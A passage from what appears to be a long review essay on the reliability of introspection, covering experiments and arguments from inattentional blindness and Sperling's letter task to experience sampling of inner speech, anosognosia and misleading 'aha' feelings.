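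The reviewer also regretted that no group had looked for the line with full attention. Without such a group, it is impossible to tell how many people missed the line because they were busy with the cross and how many would have missed it anyway.

The other reviewer, who had worked on the virtual-reality study of colour, objected that many earlier experimenters had asked several questions, not just one. Nartker and colleagues answer that most of those questions were also yes-or-no, and that people may be reluctant to take back a denial. This is a fair criticism of the colour study, in which nobody answered the questions after a scene that had kept its colour. Some of the people counted as completely unaware may have had an inkling that something was wrong.

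The same reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might come from unconscious processing, as in the usual interpretation of blindsight. Nartker and colleagues accept that this is possible. They measured sensitivity to a line and interpreted it as awareness of the line. They tentatively argue that a deliberate judgement about what one saw should count as a sign of conscious sight unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

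*Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (Rensink, 2025) offers evidence for the older view. People tracked moving items through 300 trials, half of which included an extra item that gave them a cue. Cues that people reported as unseen had different effects from those they reported as seen. Rensink concludes that people had mostly failed to perceive the cues they reported as unseen, because a cue they had perceived and then forgotten should have had the same effects as one they reported as seen. This is a good argument against forgetting, but it is less decisive against faint awareness, since a dimly seen cue might also have different effects from a clearly seen one.

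### Letters that people say they saw

Some philosophers think that people experience much more than they can ever report, and their favourite evidence is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. In other trials, a tone sounded just after the letters had vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in that row. They did not know in advance which row they would have to report, so they must have had information about roughly nine letters when the tone sounded. When the tone was delayed by about a second, most of the advantage was gone.

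The philosopher Ned Block believes people who say they saw all the letters. He thinks they consciously experience nearly all of them in detail, but only a few letters reach the memory needed for a report, and the rest fade while people are naming the first ones. In his terms, experience "overflows" what people can report. If he is right, an experimenter who counts only the letters people can name will underestimate what they experienced.

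Sperling's results show that the information survived for a moment, but not that it was conscious. The brain might have held the letters unconsciously until the tone directed attention to one row, and only that row might then have become conscious in detail. People would be able to name three letters from any row whether this happened or they were conscious of all the letters in detail from the start.

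Sid Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and Jérôme Sackur proposed that people have partial information about most of the letters, such as a few strokes and curves, and that their expectations fill in the rest. To test this, they secretly put false letters, made by rotating or flipping real ones, into the rows that people did not have to report. People still felt that they had seen only real letters. If they had experienced every shape in detail, we might expect them to have noticed the false ones.

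A defender of Block can reply that noticing a false letter takes more than seeing its shape. A person might experience a backwards R exactly as it was but not classify it as wrong, much as the film's viewers may have seen the scarf without noticing that it had disappeared. The false letters are therefore better evidence that people failed to recognise what was there than that their experience lacked detail.

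Researchers have also tested whether people take in something general about letters they are not attending to. In a variant of Sperling's task with coloured letters, people attended to one row but could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, apparently without remembering fewer letters from the attended row. Some took this as a sign of rich experience that requires no attention. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence that the finding does not extend further from the centre of gaze, where most of the visual field lies. Even at the centre, an impression of varied colours is much less than a detailed experience of each letter.

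Filling-in does not show whether the people in these experiments misjudged their own experience. If expectation turned a few strokes into a complete R before the person became aware of the letter, they experienced an R and were wrong only about what was on the screen. If they experienced only strokes and later inferred that they had seen an R, they were wrong about their experience. An experimenter cannot easily tell these cases apart by asking about a particular letter, because the question directs attention to the letter and may change how the person experiences or remembers it.

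## Disputed descriptions of emotion, inner speech and the stream of thought

An experimenter can check a report of the letters on a screen against the screen, but nobody can check a description of how joy feels or what thinking is like in that way. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people often go badly wrong about their current experience, even when they are calm, sincere and in no hurry. Most people assume that such descriptions need no checking because the feeling is right there for them to describe. Other philosophers had already accepted that people misjudge their motives, and that stress, illness or haste can spoil judgements about experience. Schwitzgebel extends the doubt to judgements about the most basic features of experience, made in good conditions.

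### Joy, anger and thinking

Schwitzgebel finds that most people cannot easily say whether joy is always the same feeling or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes a sense of expansion, or whether it is just the feeling of changes in the body, as William James seems to have thought. They could much more easily say how many wheels a car has. He thinks the difficulty is more than a lack of words, because the feeling itself seems unclear, whereas someone who cannot name the exact shade of their orange car still sees the shade perfectly well.

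Some of these questions are too general for introspection alone to answer. Uriah Kriegel, who reviewed Schwitzgebel's later book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that everyone can see chairs, but no one can tell just by looking whether all chairs have something in common. But Schwitzgebel also asks about a single emotion in the present. He invites readers to recall something that still annoys them and say where the annoyance is, how much of it is bodily, and whether it involves images or words. He finds this much harder than describing the desk in front of him.

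Schwitzgebel's example of an actual error, rather than mere uncertainty, comes from home. His wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He honestly tries to find the anger, and denies it. He says he is usually wrong on these occasions, because she reads his face better than he reads his feelings. He may be right, but a face can show that someone is angry without showing that they feel angry. Schwitzgebel reasonably doubts that the anger is unfelt in every such case, but he has no way to show that it was felt in this one.

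His other main case is thought. When people think of the Prince of Wales, they may picture his face or silently say his name. Philosophers disagree about whether the thinking also has a feel of its own. In 2002, David Chalmers and David Hoy ran a summer seminar for professional philosophers of mind in Santa Cruz, California, and devoted a week to this and related questions. In a poll at the end of the week, 17 participants said thought has its own feel and 8 said it doesn't. As Schwitzgebel remembers it, he and one other participant said they didn't know.

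Of the experts who took a side, 32% were wrong about their own experience if the 17 were right, and 68% were wrong if the 8 were right. Either way, several had a false belief about something that had been happening in their minds all week.

### From disagreement to error

Schwitzgebel's inference from the poll goes roughly like this:

1. Careful people in good conditions describe their thinking in incompatible ways.
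2. They disagree about the experience and not just about words.
3. Their experiences do not differ in the way their descriptions do.
4. So some of them are wrong about a basic, constant feature of their own experience.
5. They reached their descriptions by the method that people normally use to judge their experience, whatever it is.
6. So that method is unreliable, even in good conditions.

Schwitzgebel adds similar cases, including mental imagery and the clarity of peripheral vision, and concludes that introspection of current experience is unreliable in general. His argument doesn't depend on who is right, because if he is mistaken about his own thoughts or vision, he is another example of a careful person misled by introspection.

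The philosophers in Santa Cruz may have disagreed partly about words. Schwitzgebel accepts this for a split within the minority, between those who said that thought has no feel at all and those who said that its feel consists entirely of images. He doesn't think it explains the main dispute, because when he tries the exercise himself, he finds it hard to tell whether anything is there besides the images. But vague words can produce the same uncertainty, just as someone can see a man's thin hair perfectly well and still not know whether to call him bald.

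The poll also came after a week of debate, so the answers may have reflected philosophical argument as much as introspection. The poll is better evidence that experts can hold false beliefs about their experience than that introspection produced those beliefs.

#### Perhaps people differ

Both groups could be right if thoughts have a feel of their own for some people but not for others. Schwitzgebel replies that human beings vary within limits. Feet, for example, can be bony or fat, but they all have skin on the outside and long bones running to the toes. He would take the suggestion more seriously if people who described their experience differently also differed in physiology or did very differently on tests. Nobody has found such a difference between philosophers who believe that thoughts have their own feel and those who don't.

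This is a good reply to the idea that some people have a whole category of experience that others lack. It is weaker where people may differ only in how often they have a familiar kind of experience, such as talking silently to themselves.

#### Perhaps the cases are too hard

The philosopher Tim Bayne objects to the general conclusion. Schwitzgebel admits that it is hard to be wrong about seeing red when looking straight at a bright red object, or about being in severe pain, but he complains that judging introspection only by these cases "rigs the game". Bayne replies that judging it only by the hard cases does the same, and that we need to know what makes those cases hard before we can generalise.

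Schwitzgebel replies that nobody has found a natural boundary around the easy cases. People describe the colour of an apple, the clarity of their whole visual field and the bodily side of an emotion with similar confidence, and apparently by the same method, so it would be arbitrary to call only the successful judgements introspection. This answers anyone who denies that the failures are introspection, but Bayne doesn't need to deny it. Introspection can be useful even if it is reliable only for some kinds of experience, provided that we know which ones, just as a thermometer that works only between 0° and 100° is useful to someone who knows its range.

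Maja Spener has proposed a way to find the range of cases in which introspection is reliable. She looks for practical skills that seem to depend on accurate introspection, such as focusing binoculars or ordering the right amount of food. If people were usually wrong about how blurry things look or how hungry they are, they would be bad at these tasks. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, likes the idea but doubts that the skills need introspection. A camera can focus itself without introspecting, and a diner may go by the time of day, their last meal and signals from the stomach, without judging how hungry they feel. When he examined his own hunger a little over an hour after lunch, his stomach felt not quite normal and his head was foggy, but he couldn't tell whether he needed food, coffee or sleep, though he has no such trouble when he is ravenous.

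#### Perhaps introspection is not to blame

Kriegel thinks many of the errors come from reasoning. When people check one object after another and conclude that the whole scene was clear at once, each observation is correct and only the conclusion is wrong. Kriegel calls this a fallacy "of reasoning, not introspecting".

He and Schwitzgebel disagree partly because they use the word "introspection" differently. Schwitzgebel uses it for whatever people normally do to reach a judgement about their experience, including any inference. An experimenter who has only the final judgement gets the result of that inference as well. The distinction between observation and inference still matters in practice, because people who observe well but reason badly could learn to report only what they observed.

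Kriegel also suggests that people expect too much of introspection. He compares it to smell, which lets people tell a muffin from a brick but not twelve muffins from thirteen. Creatures that had only smell might argue for a century about whether two kinds of gardenia share a scent. Their disagreement would show that the question was hard, but their sense of smell could still be useful.

Schwitzgebel welcomes the comparison because it claims much less for introspection than Descartes did. He also shows how little Kriegel's official claim requires. Kriegel holds that, for normal people in normal circumstances, and leaving aside some elusive experiences, people who introspect an experience are more likely to have it than people who don't. That would be true if 4% of people who reported an experience had it, compared with 2% of those who didn't report it, even though 96% of the reports would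 be wrong.

Declan Smithies offers a different defense of introspection in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*. He accepts for the sake of argument that people often make introspective errors, but denies that they ever have good introspective evidence for a false belief. A realistic recording of a dog gives a listener an excellent reason to believe, wrongly, that a dog is outside. Smithies thinks nothing like this happens in introspection. Someone who expects a burn might mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. On his view, the sensation itself gives that person a perfect reason to believe it is cold, but they fail to use it.

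Schwitzgebel objects that Smithies has made this true by definition. Suppose two equally careful groups disagree about whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and one group happens to be right. Smithies must say that only this group had introspective justification for its view, although its members did nothing better than the others. Smithies answers that the group that is right may have had the justification without basing its belief on it, in which case neither group's belief is justified. This answer keeps his theory consistent but gives no reason to trust anyone's report.

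A more practical explanation is that a person might notice a feeling and be able to tell it from others, but misclassify it. Bayne suggests that boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another, so someone who can't say which of them they feel may be well aware of a mixed feeling that has no name. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people whether two feelings are the same or different, without asking them to name either. If people answered consistently but named the feelings inconsistently at other times, that would suggest they were good at detecting feelings but bad at labelling them.

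Schwitzgebel thinks that some mistakes are about the experience itself, not just what to call it. The dispute about thought seems to support him, because the philosophers disagree about whether thought has a feel of its own. But both groups may notice a sense of understanding when they think of the prince, which one group would take for the feel of thought and the other for an ordinary feeling of familiarity. In that case, neither group has overlooked or invented an experience, though at least one may still be wrong about what kind of experience it is.

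### How asking changes the answer

The mistake of thinking the refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever anyone checks, may not be limited to vision. People who believe that they constantly feel their feet in their shoes find the feeling each time they check, but checking may have produced it. Schwitzgebel (2024) reports in *Notes to Introspection* that philosophers have not settled the question. James and John Searle held that people do have such experiences all the time, at the edge of awareness.

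James also saw how hard it would be to find out. He compared introspecting a fleeting thought to grabbing a spinning top to catch its motion, or trying to turn up a gas lamp quickly enough to see the dark. Absorption in a task is hard to observe for a similar reason. A violinist who stops to examine what it is like to be lost in the music is no longer lost in it, and can describe the experience only from memory.

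Kriegel sets aside absorption, fury and the "fringe" of experience outside attention as possible exceptions to his defence of introspection. Schwitzgebel thinks the fringe is a very large exception. Nobody can say whether people experience one or two things at a time or hundreds without knowing whether the fringe exists. General theories of consciousness assume an answer from the start.

If introspection changes experience, that might also explain the disagreements. Perhaps everyone's experience is much the same until they examine it, and examining it strengthens the feel of thinking in some people and removes it in others. Each report would then be true of the person's experience when they gave it.

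Schwitzgebel points out that introspection would then reveal almost nothing about ordinary, unexamined experience. Many people also change their minds during an interview, first saying that most of their visual field is clear and later that only a small part is. If both reports were true, their experience would have changed drastically without their noticing, and they would be wrong to think that they had corrected a mistake. Finally, people also disagree when they report what they experienced just before they began to introspect, which introspection came too late to alter.

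### Is there a stream of consciousness?

In *Delusions of consciousness*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2016) applies the refrigerator argument to consciousness as a whole. She starts from the question "Am I conscious now?" People who ask it repeatedly nearly always get the answer yes, so they conclude that they are conscious in this way all the time, with one self observing a continuous flow of thoughts and sensations.

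Blackmore thinks that when people ask themselves what they are conscious of, the asking makes their experience briefly seem unified. The brain is always doing many things in parallel. The question prompts it to group some of these processes together and connect them to a representation of the self as an observer. When the person stops asking, the grouping ends and the processes continue separately. People notice the unity every time they check, so they wrongly assume that it lasts in between.

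She calls the theory that people build on their immediate sensations a delusion, but she does not dispute the sensations themselves, such as cold fingers on a keyboard or birdsong outside the window.

One of Blackmore's examples comes from a walk up some steep, uneven steps. She was noticing the rhythm of her feet when she asked herself whether she was conscious, and then what she had been conscious of a moment earlier. She remembered the crunch of her shoes, her breathing and the sun on her shoulders. Then she was startled to remember that two steps before, she had looked at her watch and seen that it was nearly noon. The memory was vivid, but it came only because she had asked. Blackmore concludes that there is no answer to whether she was conscious of looking at the watch. In her view, people attribute consciousness to some of their thoughts and actions afterwards, and there is no further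 fact about which ones were conscious at the time. If so, there is no continuous stream of consciousness, and researchers looking for the brain activity that makes a process conscious will never find it.

Blackmore is right that repeated checks cannot establish a continuous stream, but they can't rule one out either. A refrigerator whose light stayed on because of a broken switch would pass the same checks. Her denial of the stream depends on a further claim, that neither brain research nor trained introspection reveals any difference between conscious and unconscious processes. Her introspective evidence includes many years of meditation and the efforts of hundreds of students, but these people were asking the question that, on her account, disturbs the answer. Brain scans do show different activity for stimuli that people report and stimuli that they don't. Blackmore can reply that these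 differences accompany the attribution of consciousness rather than consciousness itself, which is currently hard to disprove.

#### A gap in experience or a gap in memory?

Suppose a clock chimes while a woman is reading, and a minute later she says she heard nothing. She may have had no experience of the chime, or she may have heard it and forgotten. Experimenters could test this by interrupting different readers one second, ten seconds or a minute after the chime. If readers hear the chime and forget it, nearly all of those interrupted after a second should report it, and fewer should do so later. If many deny it even after a second, forgetting becomes a less likely explanation. Experimenters could also check, as Rensink did with visual cues, whether unreported chimes affect people's behaviour the same way reported ones do.

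Even if the reader reported the chime promptly and accurately, she might not have been conscious of it before she was asked. The question may make a lingering trace of the sound conscious for the first time, in which case she would be right about the chime but wrong about when she began to experience it. The same doubt arose with Sperling's letters, and it applies to Blackmore's vivid memory of her watch.

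### Sampling experience at random

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to record people's experience before questions about it can alter it. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, a person goes about their ordinary life for several days with a beeper that sounds at random moments, perhaps six times a day. At each beep, the person notes what they were experiencing in the second or two before it.

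Within about 24 hours, interviewers go through these moments with the person. They try to avoid questions that suggest what the person might have experienced, such as "Were you innerly arguing?" They also steer the person away from remarks about what they usually do. One interviewer writes a description of each moment and sends it to the others for correction, and the team reviews all the descriptions after the last day. The researchers then classify each moment independently.

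Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, list the five most common kinds of experience: inner speaking, mental images, feelings, attention to a sensation, and "unsymbolized thinking", which is thought without words or images. The last is close to what the majority in Santa Cruz believed in. They admit that a beep disturbs the experience too. But the person doesn't choose when it sounds, so the sampled moments should be typical of their day.

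#### How often people talk to themselves

Many people would say they talk to themselves silently almost all the time. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a sampling study of young adults in which inner speech occurred in 26% of the sampled moments, with individuals ranging from 0% to 75%. A later study, in which people reported their experience from inside a brain scanner, found 29%.

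Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, compared questionnaires directly with sampling and found that the questionnaire estimates were two to four times as high. They suspect that people overestimate how often they have such experiences. Someone who wonders whether they are talking to themselves is likely to begin doing so, and would therefore find inner speech whenever they checked for it.

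Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, reject the comparison. One of the questionnaires, the Self-Talk Scale, has 16 items about how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. Its scores cannot show how much of the whole day people spend in inner speech, just as how often people carry umbrellas on rainy days doesn't show how often they carry them overall. This objection is sound, but it is weaker against the other questionnaire, which asks people what portion of their inner experience is in words, on a scale from "None" to "All". Brinthaupt and colleagues note that the average answers for the five kinds of experience were each between 35% and 69%, adding up to far more than 100%. But the answers need not add up to 100%, because a person can have a feeling, an image and some inner speech at the same moment.

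They also argue, mistakenly, that random beeps miss inner speech because people talk to themselves in response to events. Truly random beeps will catch those events as often as they occur. Having too few beeps or too few people is a more serious problem. Hurlburt's team found almost no correlation between the questionnaire and sampling results, which might suggest that people who report a lot of inner speech don't have more of it. But the significance level of the largest correlation, 0.29 for mental images, implies a group of only about 16 people. Brinthaupt and colleagues calculate that with 12 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57.

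In a larger study, *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), 51 students filled in a general questionnaire about their inner speech and then answered at least seven random phone alerts over two weeks. Their questionnaire answers correlated with their answers to the alerts on two of the four scales. People therefore seem to know some aspects of their inner speech in general, but not all.

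The wording of the question may matter as much as the timing. The review *Inner Speech* describes an early study in which college students filled in a short questionnaire after each random beep. They reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time, roughly three times the rate that Hurlburt finds with open interviews. Perhaps direct questions lead people to report inner speech they didn't have, but open questions may also lead them to leave it out. In an experiment by Uttl and a colleague, people who had watched videos of car accidents rarely mentioned that the road was dry, but nearly all answered correctly when asked about it. The true rate of inner speech may lie between the two estimates.

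#### People who report little inner speech

If people really differ in how much they talk to themselves, they should also differ in how well they do tasks that rely on inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and judging whether words rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although earlier research had linked this skill to silent self-instruction.

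This is the kind of evidence Schwitzgebel asked for, and it makes it less likely that the two groups were just describing the same inner life in different words. Nedergaard and Lupyan also proposed a name, anendophasia, for having no inner speech at all. Lind replies in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025) that neither their results nor earlier ones show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely, because a group with little inner speech would produce the same results. Sampling couldn't easily settle the matter either, because someone who used inner speech 10% of the time would have a 15% chance of showing none at any of 18 beeps.

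In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt objects that both sides misuse his method. Psychologists usually test whether a questionnaire is valid by checking whether its scores predict other things, such as performance on a memory test. Hurlburt instead wants descriptions that are faithful to experience. A questionnaire could predict who is bad at rhymes and still give a false picture of what goes through their minds. The scanner study supports his caution, because inner speech that people produced on request to judge rhymes went with different activity in the brain's hearing and language areas from inner speech that arose by itself. A person might therefore be poor at producing inner speech for a test and still have plenty of it at other times.

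### Could training help?

The psychologist Adam Morris, who led the study of how people choose homes and films, thinks people may overlook events in their own minds the way viewers overlook a gorilla during a basketball game. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, calls this internal inattentional blindness. Psychologists often conclude from experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's that people have no access to their mental processes, but Morris suggests that people have never paid attention to some of these processes.

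When asked whether homicides are common, for instance, people often judge by how easily they can think of examples. Most don't notice themselves doing this. Morris thinks they could learn to notice it, although they could never observe how the brain retrieves each example. Many therapists already assume something similar. Aaron Beck, a founder of cognitive therapy, reported that his patients had automatic thoughts they were only dimly aware of until he directed their attention to them.

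Morris admits that the evidence is thin. In one line of research, people who had been unaware of their automatic attitudes to social groups could predict them fairly well once experimenters told them to pay attention to their reactions. In another, volunteers who got feedback on their confidence in a visual task became better at judging their own accuracy, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. Both groups may have become better at guessing what their minds were doing without observing any more of it.

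He proposes tests that could separate the two. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity has influenced them. Researchers could train people to attend to their thoughts and see whether they start to report the influence. The effect disappears when an item is shown repeatedly without other items in between. Someone who had only picked up the theory that familiarity breeds liking would probably report an influence in that case too, whereas someone who could observe the process would not. Researchers could also give the same training to people who watch a video of the participant, and see whether participants improve more than the viewers.

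The comparison with the gorilla is imperfect. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* showed that people who deny noticing an object may still have some information about it. Morris allows for this, and says that unnoticed mental events may be dim or quickly forgotten rather than entirely unconscious. A bigger difference is that viewers see the gorilla as soon as someone points it out, while people apparently need long practice to notice their own thoughts. Morris offers several explanations, including that mental events are faint and last only a fraction of a second. These are plausible, but they make his hypothesis harder to refute, because anyone whose training fails can say they needed more.

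Training may also change the experience it is supposed to reveal. Schwitzgebel did some exercises from Titchener's manual, and his experience of certain figures gradually came to match Titchener's descriptions. He could not tell whether he had become a better observer or had begun to see the figures differently. Kriegel accepts that training may alter the details of an experience but thinks it could hardly create a new kind of experience. If trained observers came to agree that thinking has its own feel, he would believe them. But they might have learned from their teacher what they were supposed to find. When Morris studies liking, he can guard against this by comparing what people say about familiarity with the choices they make. Nobody yet has a similar check on whether thinking has its own feel.

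## Why beliefs about one's own mind feel certain

Someone who mistakes a distant square tower for a round one can walk closer or ask a friend, and will usually give up the belief easily. A man who insists that he is not angry, or that he sees the whole room sharply, has no similar way to check, yet he may be more certain of this than he would be of the tower's shape. If confidence is the distance between the evidence and a criterion, strong evidence would explain his certainty, but people are also sure when their evidence is weak. The shoppers, for example, were sure that position had not influenced them, though they had no way to tell from their experience.

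The certainty is uneven, though. Caporuscio (2021), in *Introspection and Belief*, quotes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's observation that a pain or a colour seems to be right there and beyond doubt, but becomes elusive as soon as one tries to say exactly what it is like. Researchers therefore have to explain both why people are so sure before anyone presses them and why some stay sure afterwards. They have suggested that the brain gives no sign that anything is missing, that people can have a feeling of insight about a wrong idea, that people think introspection is more reliable than it is, and that nobody else can easily correct them. All four suggestions could be true, but some have much more evidence than others.

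### No sign that anything is missing

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people cannot recognise most of the brain's representations as representations. On his account, someone looking at a red mug is using a model that the brain has built. They cannot attend to the stages that built it, so they seem to be in direct contact with the mug. He calls such representations transparent, because people look through them as they look through a clean window. But people usually know that a daydream is their own product, and a lucid dreamer knows this about the whole scene. Ordinarily, though, people do not recognise the representation as one, so the belief they form from it seems to record a plain fact.

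If Metzinger is right, missing information doesn't have to feel like a gap. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but nobody sees a hole there. Some people don't notice far greater losses after a stroke.

#### Denying blindness

A stroke that damages the visual areas at the back of both halves of the brain can blind a person whose eyes still work. In Anton's syndrome, the person denies being blind. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, said she could see and invented descriptions of her surroundings. Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues (2022), in *Anton syndrome*, report a man, also 83, who made no eye contact and did not blink at a threatening gesture. He failed tests in every part of his visual field, but he too said he could see.

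Neurologists do not know why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the explanation that damage to the fibres beneath the parietal lobe disconnects the visual areas from other regions. The parts of the brain that produce speech would then get no signal that vision had failed. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* mentions memory loss or confusion as another possible cause, and also a "visual monitor" in the brain.

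A lost monitor would explain why a patient does not report darkness, but not why she describes a room. Caporuscio adopts a suggestion by Georg Goldenberg and colleagues that these patients have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. She combines it with a standard theory that delusions require two faults. The first is an odd experience that suggests an implausible idea, here "I can see". The second is a failure to weigh that idea against contrary evidence, such as the doctor's verdict, collisions with furniture and the memory of what seeing was like. Patients also have a strong motive not to believe they are blind.

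Patients with Anton's syndrome may not be wrong about their experience. If they were hallucinating a room, they would be right that they were having a visual experience and wrong only about whether they could see. Caporuscio replies that their brains lack the activity that normally accompanies hallucinations. But if Goldenberg is right, they do have vivid imagery, and it's hard to say how far someone who calls vivid imagery "seeing" has misjudged the experience.

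#### Denying paralysis

The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in 1914 for two patients who seemed unaware that their left side was paralysed. *The neurological implications of metacognition* puts its frequency at 10–18% of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, some patients are merely indifferent to the paralysis. In severe cases, a patient asked to clap may say she has clapped, although one arm never moved.

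The leading explanation is a fault in monitoring. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* describes "comparators" in the brain, which check the movement a person intends, and the sensations it should produce, against the sensations that arrive. The brain corrects small mismatches without the person noticing, and only large ones reach awareness. If the comparators fail, or register only enormous mismatches, a patient who intends to clap receives no error signal and believes that she has clapped. A version of this can happen without brain damage. In the paper's experiment, healthy people became worse at noticing when a movement they saw was not theirs after training with noise added to the view of their own reaching movements.

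A silent comparator explains why a patient thinks she is clapping, but not why she still thinks so when the doctor holds up the motionless arm. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* looks for that answer in the way people revise beliefs. In Bayesian learning, a person combines an old belief with a new observation and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

new belief = (w₁ × old belief + w₂ × observation) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

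Suppose a patient who denies her paralysis rates her ability to clap at 9 out of 10, then tries and observes a result worth 0. If she gives her old belief and the observation equal weight, her new rating should be 4.5. If the old belief has nine times the weight of the observation, the rating falls only to 8.1, but ten such failures would still bring it down to about 4.3. A strong prior belief alone therefore cannot sustain her denial for long. She must also give each failure almost no weight, or fail to register or remember it. The researchers tried out a task based on this idea with 26 patients who had had right-hemisphere strokes. The task asked for their beliefs before and after a movement, on the side of space that such patients tend to neglect and on the other side. It was sensitive to unawareness of paralysis.

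Patients' denial of their paralysis also has older, competing explanations. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* recounts that Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn saw the denial as an unconscious defence against catastrophe. Relatives told them that the patients who denied their paralysis had been prone to denial before the stroke. But the relatives gave these descriptions after the stroke, and watching someone deny a paralysed arm could easily have brought earlier denials to mind. Other researchers think that patients get no sensation from the limb that would reveal its weakness, or that they feel it move, as amputees feel a missing hand. If patients do feel the limb move, they are right about the feeling and wrong about the arm, so their error is about the body rather than their own experience.

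The disorder also doesn't prove that a stroke can destroy a special faculty of self-awareness. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* surveys the evidence and finds that patients are even more often unaware of neglecting the left side of space than of being paralysed. This suggests that after damage to the right hemisphere, people tend not to notice any of the resulting problems.

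### An "aha" about the wrong thing

People are sometimes sure of an idea because of how it came to them. A solution that comes with a sudden "aha" is more likely to be right than one without it, so trusting the feeling is a sensible habit. But the feeling itself doesn't show which idea caused it, so if an "aha" about one thing coincides with a thought about another, the thought may seem truer than it should.

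In *Discovery Misattribution*, Dougal and Schooler found that people who had just solved an anagram were more likely to think they had seen the word on an earlier list, whether or not it had been there. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) later tested judgments of truth in *The dark side of Eureka*. They asked 300 people to rate factual statements, some of which contained a scrambled word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". Solving the anagram made statements seem truer even when they were false, especially if it came with an "aha". The averages differed by about 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.63).

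In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) used 15 claims that nobody can prove instead of facts. One was "Free will is a powerful ____", with the letters "oinliusl" underneath. Participants had 15 seconds to solve the anagram, then saw the complete claim, rated its truth from 1 to 12 and said whether they had experienced an "aha" moment. The team tested 1,500 people and repeated the experiment with another 1,500.

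| | Average truth rating with an "aha" | Without | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 | 0.23 |
| Repeat | 7.34 | 6.52 | 0.25 |

The effect is less than half the size of the one in 2020, but it replicated well. Its cause is less clear, because the experimenters could not control who had an "aha" moment on which claim. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may see the missing word at once, feel an "aha" and rate the claim as true, in which case the belief caused the "aha". Laukkonen and colleagues answer that widely believed claims produced no more "aha" moments than widely doubted ones, but each person may still have had more of them for the claims they personally believed.

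A second experiment adds a little evidence. Some people solved each anagram without seeing the claim, waited ten seconds and then rated the claim. An "aha" made almost no difference to their ratings (d = 0.03). The team concludes that the feeling and the claim must coincide for the feeling to affect the rating. But these people also could not use their opinion of the claim to guess the word, so the result fits the other explanation too. The best evidence comes from comparing whole groups, because people were assigned to them at random. Those who solved the anagram alongside the claim gave an average rating of 6.94, against 5.98 for those who had to wait. Solving a puzzle inside a claim seems to make the claim more convincing, though completing the sentence may matter as much as the "aha".

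The feeling can also mislead people about the problem they are working on. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022), 150 students studied words such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and were then given an anagram that looked like "gardener" but was really "endanger". Students had an "aha" for a wrong answer on 37% of these trials, compared with 7% to 9% for other anagrams. They rated the intensity of the false insights at 5.8 out of 10 and the correct ones at 6.1, a difference probably too small to help much in telling them apart.

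False insights may also be hard to give up. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, people checked their answers against the correct ones and sometimes still marked a wrong answer as right. Their "aha" ratings averaged 3.29 in those cases, compared with 2.44 for wrong answers they recognized as wrong.

People have no correct answer to check their introspection against, and there is some evidence that insight misleads people more in such cases. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who rated the creativity of their best idea each day and again six months later. Ratings of the writers' "aha" ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because only physicists can check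 an idea against a correct answer. However, ratings of the writers' other ideas rose from 3.95 to 4.33, so part of the change may be extreme ratings drifting back towards the middle.

People also report "aha" experiences by introspection. In Wiley and Miller (2026), *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, 377 students solved four puzzles designed to send them down a wrong path first. The students gave the highest "aha" ratings when their first move had been correct, contrary to the classic theory that the "aha" comes from escaping the wrong path. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an "aha" from cues such as ease and pleasure, so these experiments may have measured how pleasant or fluent a solution was.

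None of the claims in these studies was about the participant's own current experience. A flash of conviction during meditation or an argument about consciousness might become attached to a belief about one's own mind in the same way, but that is an extrapolation.

### A theory of privileged access

People may trust their introspection because they have a theory that it is trustworthy. Carruthers thinks everyone is born with this theory. To test this, he proposed asking people whether Mary could be deciding to go to the well without knowing it. In unpublished pilot work, members of the Shuar people of Ecuador said this was impossible, but accepted that someone else, John, might not know what Mary was deciding.

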